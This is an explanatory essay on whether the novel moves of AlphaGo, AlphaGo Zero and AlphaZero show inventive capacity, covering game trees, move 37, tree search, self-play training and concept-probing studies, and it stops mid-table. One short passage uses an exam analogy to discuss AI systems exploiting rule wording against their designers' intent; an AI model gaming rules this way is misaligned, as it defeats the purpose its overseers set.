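# Novel strategies of superhuman game AIs as evidence about inventive capacity

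## What can be new in a game whose rules never change?

DeepMind built the computer program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it defeated Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. Its successor, AlphaZero, taught itself Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone and became stronger than any human at all three. Both programs played moves that professionals had overlooked or learned to avoid, some of which professionals later adopted. The best known is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, recalled in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that commentators at first took it for a mistake.

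People disagree about what such moves are evidence of. Some think a program that finds what Go players missed for three thousand years can invent, and will eventually invent things elsewhere. Others think it searched a set of possibilities already fixed by the rules, and did so better than people can. Choosing between these views first requires knowing what the rules of a game fix and what they leave open.

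### Two games and their trees

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays in place unless the opponent fills the last empty point next to its group, which removes the whole group from the board. No move may recreate an earlier position. The game ends when both players pass. Each player scores the territory they control, White gets extra points for moving second (7.5 in the version AlphaGo learned), and the player with the higher score wins.

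Each side in chess has sixteen pieces of six kinds on a board of 64 squares, and each kind moves differently. A player captures by moving onto an enemy piece's square, and wins by attacking the enemy king so that no legal move can save it. Many games end in a draw.

Neither game has dice or hidden cards, so both players always know everything about the position, which game theorists call perfect information. The rules of both games also define every legal move and determine who has won, and players can't change them.

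From such rules anyone could in principle draw a game tree, a branching diagram of every possible continuation from a position. The root is the starting position, each branch is a legal move, and each path ends where a game ends. Noughts and crosses has 765 different positions and 26,830 different games, ignoring rotations and reflections of the grid. In *Combinatorics of Go*, Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) counted 57 legal positions and 386,356,909,593 possible games of Go even on a board of two by two points. They also computed the exact number of legal positions on the full board, which is about 2 × 10^170, compared with some 10^80 atoms in the known universe.

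Chess is smaller but still has far too many positions to examine one by one. In *John's Chess Playground*, Tromp estimates that about 4.8 × 10^44 positions are legal. He sampled 2 million positions at random and, with help from other programmers, established whether a legal game could reach each one.

There are more possible sequences of moves than positions, because many sequences lead to the same position. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper on AlphaGo, gives about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game for Go. These figures imply about 10^123 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go.

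### The result exists before anyone finds it

Noughts and crosses is small enough to solve completely by working backwards. The analysis starts from finished games, where the rules determine the result, and steps back one move at a time. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position, and a draw otherwise. Repeating this back to the empty grid shows that the game is a draw if neither player blunders.

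Suppose that in that drawn game X opens in a corner, O takes the centre, and X takes the opposite corner. Surprisingly, O now has to play on a side, although children learn early that corners are worth more because three lines run through a corner and only two through a side. If O takes a corner, X takes the last one, which blocks O's line and makes two threats at once, and O can stop only one of them. A seven-year-old who works this out has discovered something, but the side move was already legal and already saved the draw.

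The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo applied this kind of thinking to chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated his paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and concluded that most modern textbooks misreport it. Zermelo asked whether a chess position has a value that can be defined mathematically, without psychological notions such as a "perfect player", and it does. If White has continuations that force a win whatever Black does, the position is a win for White. If White has none of those but can put off losing forever, it is a draw. If White can do neither, Black can force a win.

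Zermelo cared more about how quickly a winning player can win, and his proof on that point had a gap. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König noticed it, and another Hungarian, László Kalmár, closed it in a paper of 1928–29. Zermelo's 1913 paper does not contain the method of working backwards from finished games, although many textbooks credit him with it. Kalmár also gave the clearest statement of the result, that every position is a forced win for one player, a forced win for the other, or a draw that both can hold. In Go, White's compensation includes half a point, so no game can end level, and the empty board must already be a forced win for Black or for White, though nobody knows which.

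We can know that a game has a definite result under perfect play without knowing what that result is. Researchers call a game weakly solved when they know the result from the starting position and strongly solved when they know it from every reachable position (*Strongly Solving 2048 4x3*, 2025). Checkers was solved in 2007. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) proved that Othello, which has about 10^28 positions, is a draw. In Go, researchers have solved only very small boards. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) lists the five-by-five board and most rectangles of up to 30 points, and notes that the team behind many of these results released no code or proof data, so other researchers have had to take those results on trust. Zermelo remarked that if someone settled the starting position of chess, chess would "lose the character of a game at all".

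A strategy, meaning a complete plan with a reply to everything the opponent might do, cannot be new to the game. Before anyone had played Go, its rules already determined every such plan and how well each one does. When people call a move new, they must mean that it was new to somebody, such as a child, a club or the world's professionals.

Something found inside a game can still matter. The alphabet contains every novel in much the same sense, since there are only finitely many strings of letters of a given length, but few people think novelists less inventive because of it. Unlike the alphabet, the rules of Go also supply the evaluator, meaning whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, because they determine who wins a finished game. Whether a novel succeeds is left to its readers.

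It is also easy to produce something new in Go. With 10^170 positions available, two beginners placing stones at random will soon reach one that nobody has ever seen. From here on, "novelty inside the rules" means a legal move or plan that experts had not used or had judged bad, whether or not it works. The cases worth explaining are the ones that turn out to work. The philosopher Marta Halina, in *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), borrows Margaret Boden's definition of creative products as novel, surprising and valuable. In Go, novelty and surprise depend on the observer, while value, if it means helping to win, is determined by the game tree.

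### Playing well without the whole tree

Go's game tree is too large for any computer to work back through. Silver and colleagues started from the premise that every position has a true result under perfect play, and they built AlphaGo to estimate that result from a small sample of the tree. AlphaGo makes these estimates with neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. Training gradually changes those numbers until the outputs are close to the right ones.

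A policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability of being worth considering. AlphaGo's first one learned from 30 million positions in games between people, and could then predict the human player's move 57% of the time. A policy network makes the search narrower, because the program can concentrate on a handful of moves out of 250. A value network takes a position and estimates the chance of winning from it. This makes the search shallower, because the program can stop partway down a branch and use the estimate instead of playing on to the end.

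Self-play is training in which a program improves by playing against versions of itself. The rules determine who wins, so no person has to judge the games. Training makes the program more likely to repeat moves from games it won and less likely to repeat moves from games it lost. After self-play, AlphaGo's policy network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only to imitate people.

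Monte Carlo tree search combines these parts during a match. The program starts from the current position and follows one line of play down the tree. At each step it favours moves that have done well in earlier lines, with a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly. The bonus shrinks each time the search returns to the same move. When the program reaches a position it has not examined, it evaluates that position. AlphaGo did this by mixing the value network's estimate with the result of a fast, rough game played to the end. The program then adds the evaluation to the record of every move along the line and starts again from the current position. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

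With unlimited time, the method converges on perfect play. In a match, it produces a very good guess. "Superhuman" in this field means better than people, which may still be some distance from perfect. Halina emphasizes the shrinking bonus because it directs the search towards neglected moves, including some that the policy network would not have recommended. A program that learned from human games can therefore find a move that humans would have passed over.

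AlphaGo cannot play an illegal move, because its action space, the set of actions open to an agent at a given point, consists only of the legal moves and a pass. It cannot slide a stone one point to the left or propose a larger board.

### Three things "outside the rules" can mean

Someone who doubts that AlphaGo could invent anything outside the rules may be thinking of invention as finding an action that nobody listed in advance. Halina describes a classic psychology experiment in which people receive a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and have to fix the lit candle to a wall. Few think to tack the box to the wall and use it as a shelf. People are given no list of what they may do with the objects, and most see the box only as a container for the tacks. Searching harder through the obvious actions would not help them, because those actions don't include the one they need.

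The doubt may instead be about whether an AI can make a new set of rules or ask a new question. Hassabis raises this doubt when he writes that true invention would take more than a novel Go strategy, and that an AI would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. But there is no evaluator to settle whether a game is deep, as a referee can settle who won a game of Go.

The remaining possibility is a new idea in a field outside games, such as biology or mathematics. Hassabis presents DeepMind's later work on protein structures and on faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) as growing out of AlphaGo. The matrix work is closer to Go, because a computer can check a proposed multiplication method as strictly as a referee checks a move, while a predicted protein structure has to agree with measurements of a real molecule.

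"Invention outside the rules" covers all three, but success at one is weak evidence about the others. Children make up playground games without doing anything physically unusual. A mathematician can prove an old conjecture by a new method while following the rules of logic and answering someone else's question.

### Breaking a rule and having an idea

People discussing AI also tend to confuse whether an action falls outside the rules as their makers intended them with whether the idea behind it is new. An action can have either property without the other, as a school mathematics exam can show.

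Most pupils solve the equations by the method they learned in class, which is what the examiners intended and is not new. One pupil solves them in a way the teacher has never seen, which is a new idea and within the rules. Another copies from a neighbour, which breaks the rules and is not new. Yet another pupil reads that candidates may bring "one sheet of notes" and brings a sheet the size of a tablecloth. The wording permits this, but the examiners plainly did not intend it, and nobody at that school had thought of it before.

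If half the class brings tablecloths the following year, the trick is still outside the intended rules but no longer new. Similarly, when an AI system does something its designers did not want, that alone is poor evidence of inventiveness, because the system may have learned a common trick from its training data. A solution that follows the rules may contain much more that is new.

AlphaGo's surprising moves are examples of an unfamiliar route to the solution. They were legal, they served the purpose set by the rules, and they were new to the professionals watching. Because the program could choose only legal moves, its surprises could hardly have been of any other kind, and its perfect record of keeping to the rules of Go is no evidence about what a program would do where the rules have gaps.

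## How did AlphaGo find move 37?

AlphaGo played move 37, its best-known surprise, on 10 March 2016 in Seoul, in the second of five games against Lee Sedol. It had won the first game, although few professionals had expected a close match. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil the previous October, but Fan was a 2-dan professional and Lee was 9 dan, the highest rank. Players who studied Fan's games gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10% chance in each game against Lee, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, an interview with Chris Maddison, one of AlphaGo's developers.

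### A stone on the fifth line

In game two AlphaGo played Black and moved first. It made unusual moves well before move 37. In *AlphaGo Don’t Care* (2016), Kierulf, who writes Go software, pointed out that AlphaGo played at the top of the board at move 13, when a professional would first have extended at the bottom. At move 15 it threatened to cut between two white stones, which players usually do much later. Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan professional who commentated on the match in English, wrote for the American Go Association that these moves were unconventional and fast and put Lee under pressure from the start.

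At move 37 AlphaGo placed a stone on the right-hand side, diagonally next to a lone white stone and one line closer to the centre. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent's stone towards the edge while the attacker builds strength facing the middle of the board. Every serious player knows the technique, but nobody expected AlphaGo to use it on that line.

Players count lines from the edge of the board. A row of stones on the third line encloses two points of territory per stone, and a row on the fourth line encloses three. Halina quotes the proverb "high move for influence, low move for territory", in which "high" means the fourth line and "low" the third. In the usual shoulder hit, the opponent's stone is on the third line, and the opponent gains two points with each push along it. Lee's stone was on the fourth line and AlphaGo's was on the fifth, so Lee could gain three points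 with each push. Professionals taught that influence toward the centre was not worth that much solid territory.

One of the English-language commentators called the move very surprising, and the other thought it was a mistake. Redmond wrote afterwards that it had really surprised him, and probably Lee too. Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. Fan Hui, who was advising DeepMind by then, also found the move strange at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo beat a Go world champion* quotes him as saying, "I've never seen a human play this move. So beautiful."

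Kierulf credits move 37 with justifying the early moves that had looked wrong. The threat at move 15 and a follow-up at move 29 made sense once the shoulder hit was in place, and Black ended up with about 10 points of territory in that area. Hassabis recalls that about a hundred moves later, the stone was just where AlphaGo needed it. Lee resigned after 211 moves, more than ten points behind.

The win is weak evidence that move 37 was good, because AlphaGo played about a hundred other moves in the same game. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) names move 37 as the apparent turning point, but it also describes the game as very even throughout, with commentators unsure who was ahead. A stone that turns out to be useful a hundred moves later is not necessarily a sign of foresight either, because both players have been choosing their moves around it.

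Analysis by another program is better evidence. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, which would have played one other exchange (a move and its reply) first and then the same shoulder hit. KataGo learned by self-play, without starting from human games, so the agreement can't come from a habit that both programs picked up from people. The two programs do use the same kind of networks and search, so they could share a blind spot. Still, the move was very probably sound, whether or not it decided the game.

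With move 37, AlphaGo used a familiar technique in a place where players had learned not to use it. RealKM reports that no professional had played this move in this position, but that is limited evidence of novelty, since by move 37 most professional games have reached a position that never occurred before. Fan's reaction is more informative, because he was looking at the kind of move and not only at the exact arrangement of stones.

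### From imitation to judgement

AlphaGo began by copying people, so its training must account for how it came to play differently from them. The version that Silver and colleagues describe, which beat Fan, started from 160,000 online games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS, a Go server. In Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a transcript of the documentary *AlphaGo*, a developer says the people in the training games were strong amateurs. For each position, training adjusted the policy network to give a higher probability to the move the human had chosen. This took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors.

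A network trained this way learns which moves people play, whether or not those moves are good. It gives a high probability to a bad move that strong amateurs often play and a low probability to a good move that none of them would play.

DeepMind then made a copy of this network and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Every move in a game got the same score, +1 if the network won and −1 if it lost. This penalized good moves in lost games, but such errors largely average out over 1.28 million games, which took one day. The new network won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead at all. Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

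The value network was harder to train. When the developers trained it on complete games from KGS, it memorised who had won each game and did much worse on games it hadn't seen. Its average squared error was 0.37 on those games, against 0.19 on the training games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network could learn little from them except which game they came from. The developers solved this by generating 30 million new games and taking only one position from each. The error was then 0.234 on unseen games and 0.226 on the training games.

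The way DeepMind generated those games matters for move 37. The imitating network played up to a randomly chosen point, the program made one random legal move, and the self-play network finished the game. The value network learned from the position immediately after the random move, so it practiced judging boards that often included a stone no sensible player would have put there.

By the time of the match with Lee, DeepMind had made both networks larger and had switched to training the value network on fast games that the full AlphaGo program, including its search, played against itself. DeepMind repeated this cycle of self-play and training several times.

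AlphaGo's second estimate of a position comes from a rollout, in which a much cruder policy plays both sides to the end of the game. This policy picks a human expert's move only 24% of the time, but it chooses a move in 2 microseconds, while the policy network takes 3 milliseconds. AlphaGo gave the value network and the rollout equal weight. Silver and colleagues found that this mixture won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two. They think the two complement each other because the value network approximates the result if strong players finished the game, while a rollout gives the exact result of weak players finishing it.

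### The rule for choosing what to examine

Each line of play that AlphaGo's search follows down the tree is one simulation. At every step of it, the program picks the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation of the lines searched through this move so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the prior, the probability that the policy network gives the move before any search. N is the number of times the search has tried any move from this position, and n is the number of times it has tried this one. The constant c sets how much the program explores, and DeepMind set it to 5 for the match against Fan.

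Everything after the plus sign is the exploration bonus, which is proportional to the prior and shrinks as n grows. N also keeps growing, so a move's bonus slowly rises while the search visits other moves.

P came from the network trained to imitate people, so human habit determined which moves AlphaGo searched first. DeepMind also tried using the stronger network, which had been improved by self-play, but AlphaGo played worse. The developers guess that this happened because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on a single move.

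This example, with invented numbers, shows how the program can still choose a move with a tiny prior. Suppose only two moves are legal. The familiar one has a prior of 0.9999, and its lines always average 0.10, a 55% chance of winning. The surprising one has a prior of 0.0001. Its lines would average 0.20, a 60% chance, but the program can measure this only by trying them. An untried move counts as 0, an even chance.

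| Simulations so far | Visits to familiar move | Its score | Visits to surprising move | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.595 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 58,300 | 58,300 | 0.121 | 0 | 0.121 (just ahead) |
| 58,301 | 58,300 | 0.121 | 1 | 0.260 |
| 116,600 | 58,300 | 0.129 | 58,300 | 0.200 |

For more than 58,000 simulations, the search never selects the surprising move. Then the move's score rises above the other move's, and the search tries it once. The evaluation is 0.20, and from then on the surprising move has the higher score, even though its bonus soon shrinks to almost nothing. After another 58,300 simulations it has as many visits as the other move, and one more makes it the most visited move, which is the one AlphaGo plays. The British Go Association reports that Hassabis said at the press conference after game three that AlphaGo could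 evaluate 10,000 positions a second. If each simulation evaluates one position, the whole process takes about 12 seconds, whereas AlphaGo spent more than a minute on each move in the first game.

AlphaGo plays the most visited move rather than the one with the best average because a move it has tried only a few times can have a high average by luck. If the most visited move is not also the one with the best average, AlphaGo searches for longer.

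The real search is more complicated than the example. Hundreds of moves share the probability, AlphaGo rescales the priors before using them, and many simulations run at once. Evaluations also vary widely, because half of each one depends on whether a rollout ended in a win or a loss. If the value network's estimate for the surprising move is 0.20 and the first rollout is a loss, the move's average drops to −0.4. In the example, the search would then not try the move again for about four million simulations, or nearly seven minutes.

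Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, asks whether AlphaGo, exactly as DeepMind had trained it, was bound to play the move, and lists the rollouts among the sources of chance. Bailey also reasons that move 37 must have had a very high evaluation to overcome such a low prior. But the example suggests that, with enough simulations, a modest advantage in evaluation is sufficient, because the prior affects only the bonus, and the bonus fades. Maddison similarly says that human-like preferences guide the search at first, but AlphaGo "can overwhelm that bias" if it finds moves with better outcomes.

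### What "1 in 10,000" measured

The 1 in 10,000 figure comes from a blog post that Google, DeepMind's parent company, published just after the match. According to the post, move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, based on "our data". The post doesn't explain the calculation, but the only part of AlphaGo that produces numbers of this kind is the policy network trained to predict human moves. When Maddison mentions the same figure for a move by Lee, he calls it AlphaGo's own estimate.

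So the figure is almost certainly a neural network's estimate, learned from the games of strong amateurs, of how likely such a player was to choose that point in that position. It is not a count of how often people had played the move, or the chance that AlphaGo would play it, since AlphaGo chose the move after a search that the figure leaves out. The order of magnitude is also hard to check, because the network's 57% success rate at predicting human moves is weak evidence that moves it rates at 1 in 10,000 are really played that rarely.

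The figure also doesn't measure the move's quality. There were about 325 empty points on the board at move 37, so a player choosing at random would have had about a 1 in 325 chance of picking the same one. Strong players seriously consider only a handful of points, and the little probability that remains is spread over the rest, most of which are terrible. Many blunders must have had priors about as low as move 37's. Move 37 differed from them in its evaluation, which the people watching couldn't see.

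Game five shows how hard it was for observers to tell a mistake from a creative move. AlphaGo made another strange move early in that game. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) says that it looked like a mistake but could have been a creative and effective new move. The British Go Association calls it a clear mistake, and Redmond thought it cost about 5 points. AlphaGo also won that game, so a win doesn't show that a strange move was good.

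### Lee's move 78

Lee also lost the third game, and with it the match. The fourth, on 13 March, began with the same 11 moves as the second. AlphaGo, again playing Black, built up a large area in the centre. At move 78 Lee played on a point diagonally next to the middle of the board, which gave him a way to break up that area. Professionals called the move "God's Touch". Google's post gives it the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played as move 37. AlphaGo then made several strange moves that only lost points, and eventually resigned.

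AlphaGo found one 1-in-10,000 move but was unprepared for another, probably in part because the two moves were at different depths in the search tree. AlphaGo uses the same selection rule for its opponent's replies as for its own moves. Move 37 was a candidate for the next move, so every simulation had to choose between it and the alternatives. While AlphaGo was choosing its earlier moves in game four, Lee's move 78 was several steps down the tree, in a position that only some simulations reached. In the worked example, the search first tries an unlikely move after 58,300 visits to the position, so if it visits the position only 5,000 times, it never tries the move. AlphaGo could therefore have chosen a plan without examining the best reply to it.

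AlphaGo's evaluations could also be wrong, and DeepMind knew this before the match. Fan had found what he called a big weakness while playing against AlphaGo as an adviser. In the film, a developer says the program could be "completely delusional" about certain positions, such as by treating a group of stones as safe when it was already lost. The team ran out of time to fix this. Maddison said it is hard in Go to tell which moves are decisive, and equally hard to tell which weakness led to the loss.

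That June, Aja Huang, AlphaGo's lead programmer, said that AlphaGo had been ahead until move 78 and that the team had since corrected the weakness. He said the corrected program answered the move properly and kept Black's advantage. If that is right, AlphaGo could have answered "God's Touch" and kept its lead, but Lee still deserves credit for finding a move that his opponent would answer wrongly.

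DeepMind's tests of partial versions of AlphaGo, reported by Silver and colleagues, show how much the program's strength depended on imitating people. The tests used Elo ratings, a scale on which a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. The imitating network rated 1,517 when it played without any search. A version with the search, the value network and the rollouts, but a much simpler guide to likely moves, rated 2,077. The complete single-machine program rated 2,890. Using the imitating network to guide the search therefore added about 800 points, but the network was far weaker than the complete program when it played on its own.

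AlphaGo chose move 37 because its learned evaluation of positions, tested by search, outweighed its imitation of human play. The next year, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games.

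## What did the self-taught programs rediscover, and what did they add?

AlphaGo learned from human games first, so its play can't show how much of Go a program would work out alone. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and trained without any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of training, the program won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

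### Learning from its own search

AlphaGo Zero uses one neural network where AlphaGo used two, and it drops AlphaGo's rollouts. The network's input is the last eight board positions and whose turn it is, and its output is a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.

The bigger change was in training. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle in which the network learns from the search that it guides. For every move of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and records what share of them went to each move. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this error:

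error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted. For each legal move, π is the move's share of the search and p is the probability the network gave it. The first term shrinks as the prediction approaches the result, and the second shrinks as the network's probabilities approach the search's shares. The full formula adds a small penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The improved network guides a better search, which supplies the training data for the next network.

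AlphaGo's search could choose moves that humans would rarely play, as it did at move 37, but the policy network that guided the search kept predicting human moves. When AlphaGo Zero's search favoured a move that its network had rated unlikely, training raised the network's probability for that move, and later searches started from the higher probability.

The search still has to try the move once. In the worked example earlier, the search took more than 58,000 simulations to try a move with a prior of 0.0001, but AlphaGo Zero ran only 1,600. To solve this, DeepMind mixed random noise into the priors for the next move, with a weight of one quarter. Because the noise falls mostly on a few moves, it can raise a prior of 0.0001 to several per cent. Most moves raised this way are bad, and the search soon abandons them.

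"Self-taught" here means that the program had no examples or strategic advice. DeepMind still gave it the rules, the legal moves in each position, a way to score finished games, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the position's value.

To see what the human games had contributed, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to imitate human players. In positions from professional games, this network picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught network predicted the winners of those games more accurately, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. The self-taught player was beating the imitator within 24 hours of training.

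The 49% is also a rough measure of how much the program rediscovered. Without having seen any professional moves, it ranked the professional's choice first about half the time, out of about 250 legal moves. Some of that agreement was easy to achieve, since many moves in Go are obvious replies to a threat, but random guessing would have matched less than 1% of the time.

### Corner sequences, old and new

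Go players study joseki, sequences of corner moves that they consider fair to both sides. Professionals refined these over centuries. Silver and colleagues tracked when five common joseki first appeared in AlphaGo Zero's games. They call these the small avalanche, attach and draw back, the knight's move pincer, the 5-3 point press and the pincer 3-3 point. All five appeared during the three days of training.

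After three hours of training, the program played like a human beginner, chasing captures. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory, influence, and which groups of stones can survive. It took much longer to learn ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and captures it at the edge unless a stone in the way saves it. People learn ladders almost at once, probably because they can follow the chase one forced move at a time, while the network had to learn from the results of games that a stone on the far side of the board mattered.

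The program also dropped sequences it had once favoured. At 10 hours its most frequent corner sequence was a weak one. At 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters an opponent's corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals played this too, but according to DeepMind's commentary on AlphaGo's innovations, they had long disapproved of it in the opening because the usual continuation gives the opponent too much influence towards the centre. An earlier version of AlphaGo had already avoided this by leaving out the last few exchanges and keeping the option of playing them later. AlphaGo Zero later preferred a variation that Silver and colleagues describe as previously unknown.

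The rediscoveries suggest that much joseki knowledge reflects the game itself rather than fashion, because a program with no access to human culture arrived at the same sequences. They also make the programs' departures from joseki more credible, because a program that played the standard sequence thousands of times before moving to another can't have switched because it had never found the standard one.

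It is harder to say whether human examples would have held the program back. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method but was first trained on human games. It also kept AlphaGo's rollouts and hand-designed inputs, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero used the same method to play chess and shogi as well as Go. DeepMind removed the parts that suited only Go, such as the use of rotated and reflected boards, which doesn't work in chess because pawns move in only one direction. The program also had to predict draws.

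AlphaZero's opponent in chess was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest engines of the time. Stockfish scored positions with formulas that people had written and tuned, and it examined about 70 million positions a second, compared with about 80,000 for AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (DeepMind, 2017) reports the first match, in which AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the other 72.

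Chess programmers objected to the match conditions. Each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't spend longer on critical positions, as it was designed to do. It ran 64 search threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing what they found. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, also pointed out that the version was a year old, and he expected many more draws under normal conditions.

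DeepMind played a longer match for its December 2018 paper in *Science*. Each side now had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. The first match implied an Elo lead of about 100 points, and the second a lead of about 50. Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%, but AlphaZero still won clearly.

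### Its chess plans and their human precedents

*Game Changer* (2019), by grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, is the best-known study of AlphaZero's style. Its themes include advancing the rook's pawn, giving up material for lasting activity, and confining the enemy king.

AlphaZero often pushed a rook's pawn, which is a pawn on the edge of the board, all the way to the squares beside the enemy king. Human players had done this for decades in the Yugoslav Attack, a standard line against the Sicilian Dragon opening, usually to exchange the pawn and open a path for the rook behind it. AlphaZero often left the pawn there instead. A white pawn on h6 controls g7, the square diagonally ahead of it and one of the few to which a castled black king can escape. The danger to a king with no escape is among the oldest ideas in chess. Luis Ramírez de Lucena's 1497 book includes the smothered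 mate, in which a king's own pieces block every exit.

Giving up material for activity also has a long history. Players count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one. In 1953 Tigran Petrosian, a future world champion, offered Samuel Reshevsky a rook for a bishop so that his own knight could reach a strong square, with no immediate threat. In 1962 Rashid Nezhmetdinov gave Oleg Chernikov his queen for a bishop and a knight and won slowly.

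*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) is a DeepMind study of knowledge encoded in AlphaZero that people lacked. It includes a position in which a grandmaster moved the bishop to e3, a natural developing move, while AlphaZero moved it to g5.

| Moves | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9.Bg5 h6 10.Be3 | White's bishop provokes a pawn move, then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. |
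| 10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 | Black castles, and the players exchange knights. |
| 12.Qxd4 Ng4 | White's queen takes a pawn. Black moves a knight out of the way of a bishop, which now attacks the queen. |
| 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4 | White takes the knight and lets the queen go, then recaptures the bishop. |

White has given up a queen for a bishop, a knight and a pawn, or nine points of material for seven. In return, White's remaining bishop points at the black king along a diagonal that Black's lost bishop used to guard, and White no longer has a pawn on the edge file next to that king. White has no forced win and continues to bring pieces out.

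The detour through g5 changes only the position of Black's pawn, which stands on h6 instead of h7. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better with the pawn on h6 but lost with it on h7. Provoking a weakness and giving up a queen for lasting pressure are both old ideas, but the grandmaster missed that provoking this weakness would make the queen sacrifice work.

Another of the study's puzzles combines two of the themes. White is behind in material but still takes the time to advance a rook's pawn from a4 to a6.

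### Human concepts inside the network

A program's style is only indirect evidence of what it has learned. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues examined AlphaZero's network directly in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author and had earlier used AlphaZero to try out altered rules of chess.

The researchers began with concepts that a computer can calculate from a position, such as whether a player is in check or how safe a king is. They took some from Stockfish 8's formulas and wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept they trained a probe, a weighted sum that estimates the concept from the activity in one layer of the network. If the probe is accurate on positions not used to train it, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form. They also trained probes on the raw board and on an untrained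 network, and these generally did much worse.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" reports that many human concepts could be recovered from the program's network. Estimating AlphaZero's evaluations from piece counts alone gave piece values close to the ones beginners learn. Material mattered first, and mobility and king safety became important later in training. Kramnik, who compared games from four stages of training before seeing these results, described a similar order.

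AlphaZero's agreement with Stockfish about material rose for much of the training and then fell in the later layers. In *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, Doggers connects this with Sadler and Regan's observation that AlphaZero treats unequal material differently from Stockfish 8. AlphaZero apparently learned the conventional way to value material and then moved away from it, much as AlphaGo Zero had with the corner sequences.

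Probes can detect a concept that the network doesn't use to choose moves, and they can fail even when the network has no concept that people lack. Most of McGrath and colleagues' probes stopped improving about halfway through the network, and the researchers could not tell whether the later layers were choosing moves or calculating something outside their list of concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a different chess network of grandmaster strength, whose early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy and whose deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65%.

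McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's openings with five centuries of human ones. They measured variety in bits, which can be converted into the number of equally popular first moves that would give the same variety. For people, this number rose from about 1.3 in games recorded before 1800 to 3.7 at the end of the twentieth century. Early players strongly favoured moving the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves slowly gained acceptance. For AlphaZero, the number fell from 20, which is every legal first move, to about 7 as the program dropped moves that lost.

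AlphaZero did not favour the same moves every time it was trained. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black can reply on the third move with a pawn to a6 or with a knight to f6, the Berlin Defence. Players considered the Berlin slightly inferior until Vladimir Kramnik used it successfully in his title match against Garry Kasparov in 2000. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch four times. Two of the networks gave the Berlin a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly favoured the pawn move.

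People now consider the two moves about equally good, so each run seems to have settled on one more or less by accident. A program can therefore differ sharply from human practice without having found anything better. In 1999, a single AlphaZero that always played the Berlin would have seemed to have found something human players had missed, although another copy trained the same way would have played the other move.

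### Looking for concepts that people lack

McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts they already had names for, so Schut and colleagues looked for concepts without names. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, and ran both sets through AlphaZero's network. For each layer, they calculated the rank of the resulting activity, which is the number of independent directions in which it varies. They used this as a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

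| | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input (the board itself) | 730 | 728 |
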